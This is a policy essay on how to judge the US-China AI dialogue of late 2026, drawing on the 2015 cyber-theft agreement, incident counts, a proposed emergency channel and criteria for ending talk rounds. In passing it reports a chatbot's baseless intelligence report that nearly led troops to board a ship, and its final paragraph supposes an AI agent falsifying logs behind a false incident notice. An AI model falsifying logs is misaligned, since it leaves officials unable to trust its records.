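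FireEye and the Trade Representative disagreed partly because they measured different things. FireEye counted the break-ins it detected, whatever their purpose. The Trade Representative asked whether China was still stealing commercial secrets, and a few skilled thefts were enough to show that it was. Better hackers also leave fewer traces, and the hacking seems to have moved from military units to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were harder to catch. In the campaign behind the 2018 charges, the hackers broke into companies that managed other firms' computers, so one break-in could give them access to many victims.

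The two reports also came at different times, so theft could have fallen in 2016 and recovered by 2018. Both sources had interests of their own. FireEye sold protection against hackers, although reporting a fall in attacks would have done little to help its sales, and the Trade Representative was building a legal case for tariffs.

Most likely, the promise reinforced a decline already under way, and commercial theft continued on a smaller and less visible scale before growing again. Nobody can say how much the promise contributed to the decline.

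The agreement looked successful throughout to anyone who judged it only by meetings and channels, which are the weaker signs. Ministers met to discuss cybercrime in December 2015 and twice more in 2016. They agreed on guidelines for requesting help, held a joint exercise and set up a hotline.

### Setting a baseline before the promise

To measure the effect of a promise, the two governments need to know what was happening before they made it. Suppose that investigators had searched the networks of the same 200 companies for stolen trade secrets every year from 2013, and had found thefts at 50 companies in the first year, 30 in the second and, after the promise, 12 in the third. The number had already fallen by 40 per cent in the year before the promise, and another fall of 40 per cent would have left 18 companies. The promise therefore prevented thefts at 6 companies at most, and even that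 assumes that the thieves had not become better at hiding.

AI incidents are harder to count because their number is growing quickly. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites two tallies. Stanford's AI Index recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, 55 per cent more than the year before. CLTR, a British research organisation, had recorded 1,664 cases of AI getting out of control by August 2026, 306 of them in July alone. The tallies cover different events and periods. Both depend on what companies disclose, so a good reporting channel would probably raise the numbers at first.

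The delay before officials learn of an incident is a better measure. The Australian government learned about the break-in at its health statistics portal after 84 days. Before the channel opens, each government could list the past year's incidents that it would have had to report, with the dates when each one happened and when officials first heard of it. If the typical delay then fell from several weeks to two days, the new rules would probably deserve some credit. With only four or five cases a year, one slow company could distort the average, so the governments should use the median and publish the number of cases.

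The United States and China can still set a baseline before the channel begins operating, though it is too late to set one before the September announcement. The "joint guardrails" that Trump promised on 20 November don't have a public text yet, so the two governments can decide what the guardrails should change and measure it first.

### The dialogue in early December 2026

| Sign | Known | Only claimed | Unknown |
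|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings on schedule | The leaders met in September and November; neither government announced a separate AI session in November | China counts part of the September trade talks as the first session; UDN gave 27 November for the next one | Whether officials met privately |
| Same officials | Bessent and He Lifeng still lead | None | Their deputies and technical staff |
| Matching readouts | The September texts nearly match; the Shenzhen accounts differ | Bessent's account of the military understanding | Whether a common text exists |
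| Agreed definitions | Neither government has published any | None | Whether the teams have exchanged drafts |
| Tested channel | The leaders agreed to set one up; Reuters reported in mid-November that it was not operating | None | Its starting date, its staff and whether anyone has tested it |
| Real notice | None is public | None | Whether either government has sent a private warning |
| Change at home | Neither government has publicly tied a new rule for its developers to the dialogue | Trump says that he and Xi will make joint guardrails | What the guardrails would require |

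In the table, the dialogue earns partial credit for the three weakest signs and almost none for the others. Ten weeks is not long, but the 2015 agreement did better in the same time. Its first ministerial meeting on cybercrime opened 67 days after the promise and produced the guidelines for requesting help. That agreement still failed to end the theft, so good marks on the same signs would offer little reassurance about the AI dialogue.

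The trade talks offer another comparison. Their working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry described the meeting the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. The farm talks therefore have a public record, but they produced no specific commitments and no calendar for later meetings, so they would also rate poorly on the other criteria.

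Military contacts are more regular, though their paperwork is also late. The South China Morning Post reported in November that the two armed forces were still working on their memorandum on preventing accidents. The Korea Times relayed that disagreements among American officials had slowed progress, so Beijing is not to blame for every missed date.

Since Shenzhen, neither government appears to have published any details of the larger promises, namely the guardrails and the "action plan" for strategic stability. On 1 December Elbridge Colby of the Pentagon said that Washington sought strategic stability and was open to "a deal of some kind", but he was talking about the whole relationship with China.

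A useful result from the G20 summit in Miami in December would be a date for a separate AI session, the names of the two deputies who will prepare it, and a start date for the incident channel. Another announcement of the channel without a start date would not count as progress. An announcement of guardrails would deserve more credit if it named something that developers in each country must do.

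### What talking costs

Delegates give away information even in a polite meeting. An American delegation that keeps asking about attacks on hospital networks reveals where it feels exposed, and its questions about testing may show which abilities its own models have. How much this matters depends partly on how far apart the two countries are in AI. According to the Stanford figures in Huxiu, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points in a ranking based on users' choices, which means users would prefer the American model about 55 per cent of the time. If the gap is that small, China has less to learn from an American slip. But the ranking measures how much people like a model's answers, and a model could match another on that and still be much worse at breaking into a network.

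Talks can also delay defensive measures, because officials don't want to be blamed for spoiling a summit. In 2015 the Obama administration prepared sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from hacking, then held them back around Xi's visit. The threat probably helped to produce the promise Xi made on that visit, so the delay had some benefit. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Washington, to protect the trade truce, had shelved sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security over the hacking of American telephone networks. It is harder to see how that delay helped American network security.

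The AI dialogue has not had this effect on chips. Washington tightened its rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Four days after it, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun referred reporters to Beijing's earlier objections, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. Officials are probably more likely to postpone smaller measures, such as publicly naming a hacking group or warning companies about an unsafe Chinese model, because they can do so without anyone noticing.

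The appearance of progress can also weaken the push for AI laws at home. After Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November about losing control of AI, US Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote that Congress must rein in the laboratories and that this "can't wait until 2027", VOA reported. An administration that opposes such laws could reply that it is already working on guardrails with Xi. Voters might accept that answer even if no guardrails followed, and the laboratories would go on as before.

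### The case for thin talks

Many supporters of the dialogue would accept most of these criticisms and still want it to continue. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that competition makes it very difficult for the two countries to take aggressive action together, although both want to avoid a catastrophe. Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If they are right, the realistic choice is between limited talks and none. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* calls the pledges made in Shenzhen symbolic but describes the summit as an indispensable channel for managing the gravest risks.

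An incident from the spring of 2026 supports this view. Huxiu retells a CNN report, based on four sources, about an intelligence analyst in US special operations who used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

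Huxiu suggests that the near miss led to the September agreement on a channel, since the talks in New York began two days after CNN published the story. Neither government has made that connection, and Bessent had been proposing AI protocols since May, so the timing may be a coincidence. A channel might not have stopped the operation, because Washington would probably not have asked Beijing about a ship it planned to board by surprise. It would have mattered an hour later, once American troops had boarded a Chinese ship and found no weapons parts. Officials who already knew whom to call could have explained the mistake before China decided how to respond.

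This is a good argument for keeping the talks going, provided that they produce something officials can use in an emergency. Two people who have met, a phone number that somebody answers and an agreed format for a first message would be enough. Meetings that produce none of these do not prepare the two governments for a crisis. The dialogue should therefore set up a working emergency line before it takes on anything more ambitious.

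### When to narrow or stop a round

Delegations should decide beforehand what would make them cut a round short, because it is difficult to do so calmly once the meeting has begun. Some problems call for a smaller agenda:

- The other side keeps asking for material that both have agreed to exclude, such as secret test questions or unrepaired software flaws. The delegation should drop that subject and continue with the rest.
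- One side sends no technical staff to a technical session. The leads can still discuss the channel, but they should postpone the exchange on testing.
- Two sessions in a row end without either side finishing the work it promised. The next one should cover only the emergency line.

Others justify ending the round:

- Information that one side shared in confidence turns up in an attack, or in a product made by the other side's companies.
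- One side demands that the other withhold a security warning or leave a software flaw unrepaired as the price of continuing.
- A government has knowingly sent a false incident notice and refuses to answer questions about it.

A second agency should check the evidence for each of these, since a leak may have come from a company and a false notice may rest on logs that an AI agent falsified. Whichever side ends the round should say privately what would allow it to resume. It should also keep the emergency line open, because a government caught lying may still have a real accident soon afterward.
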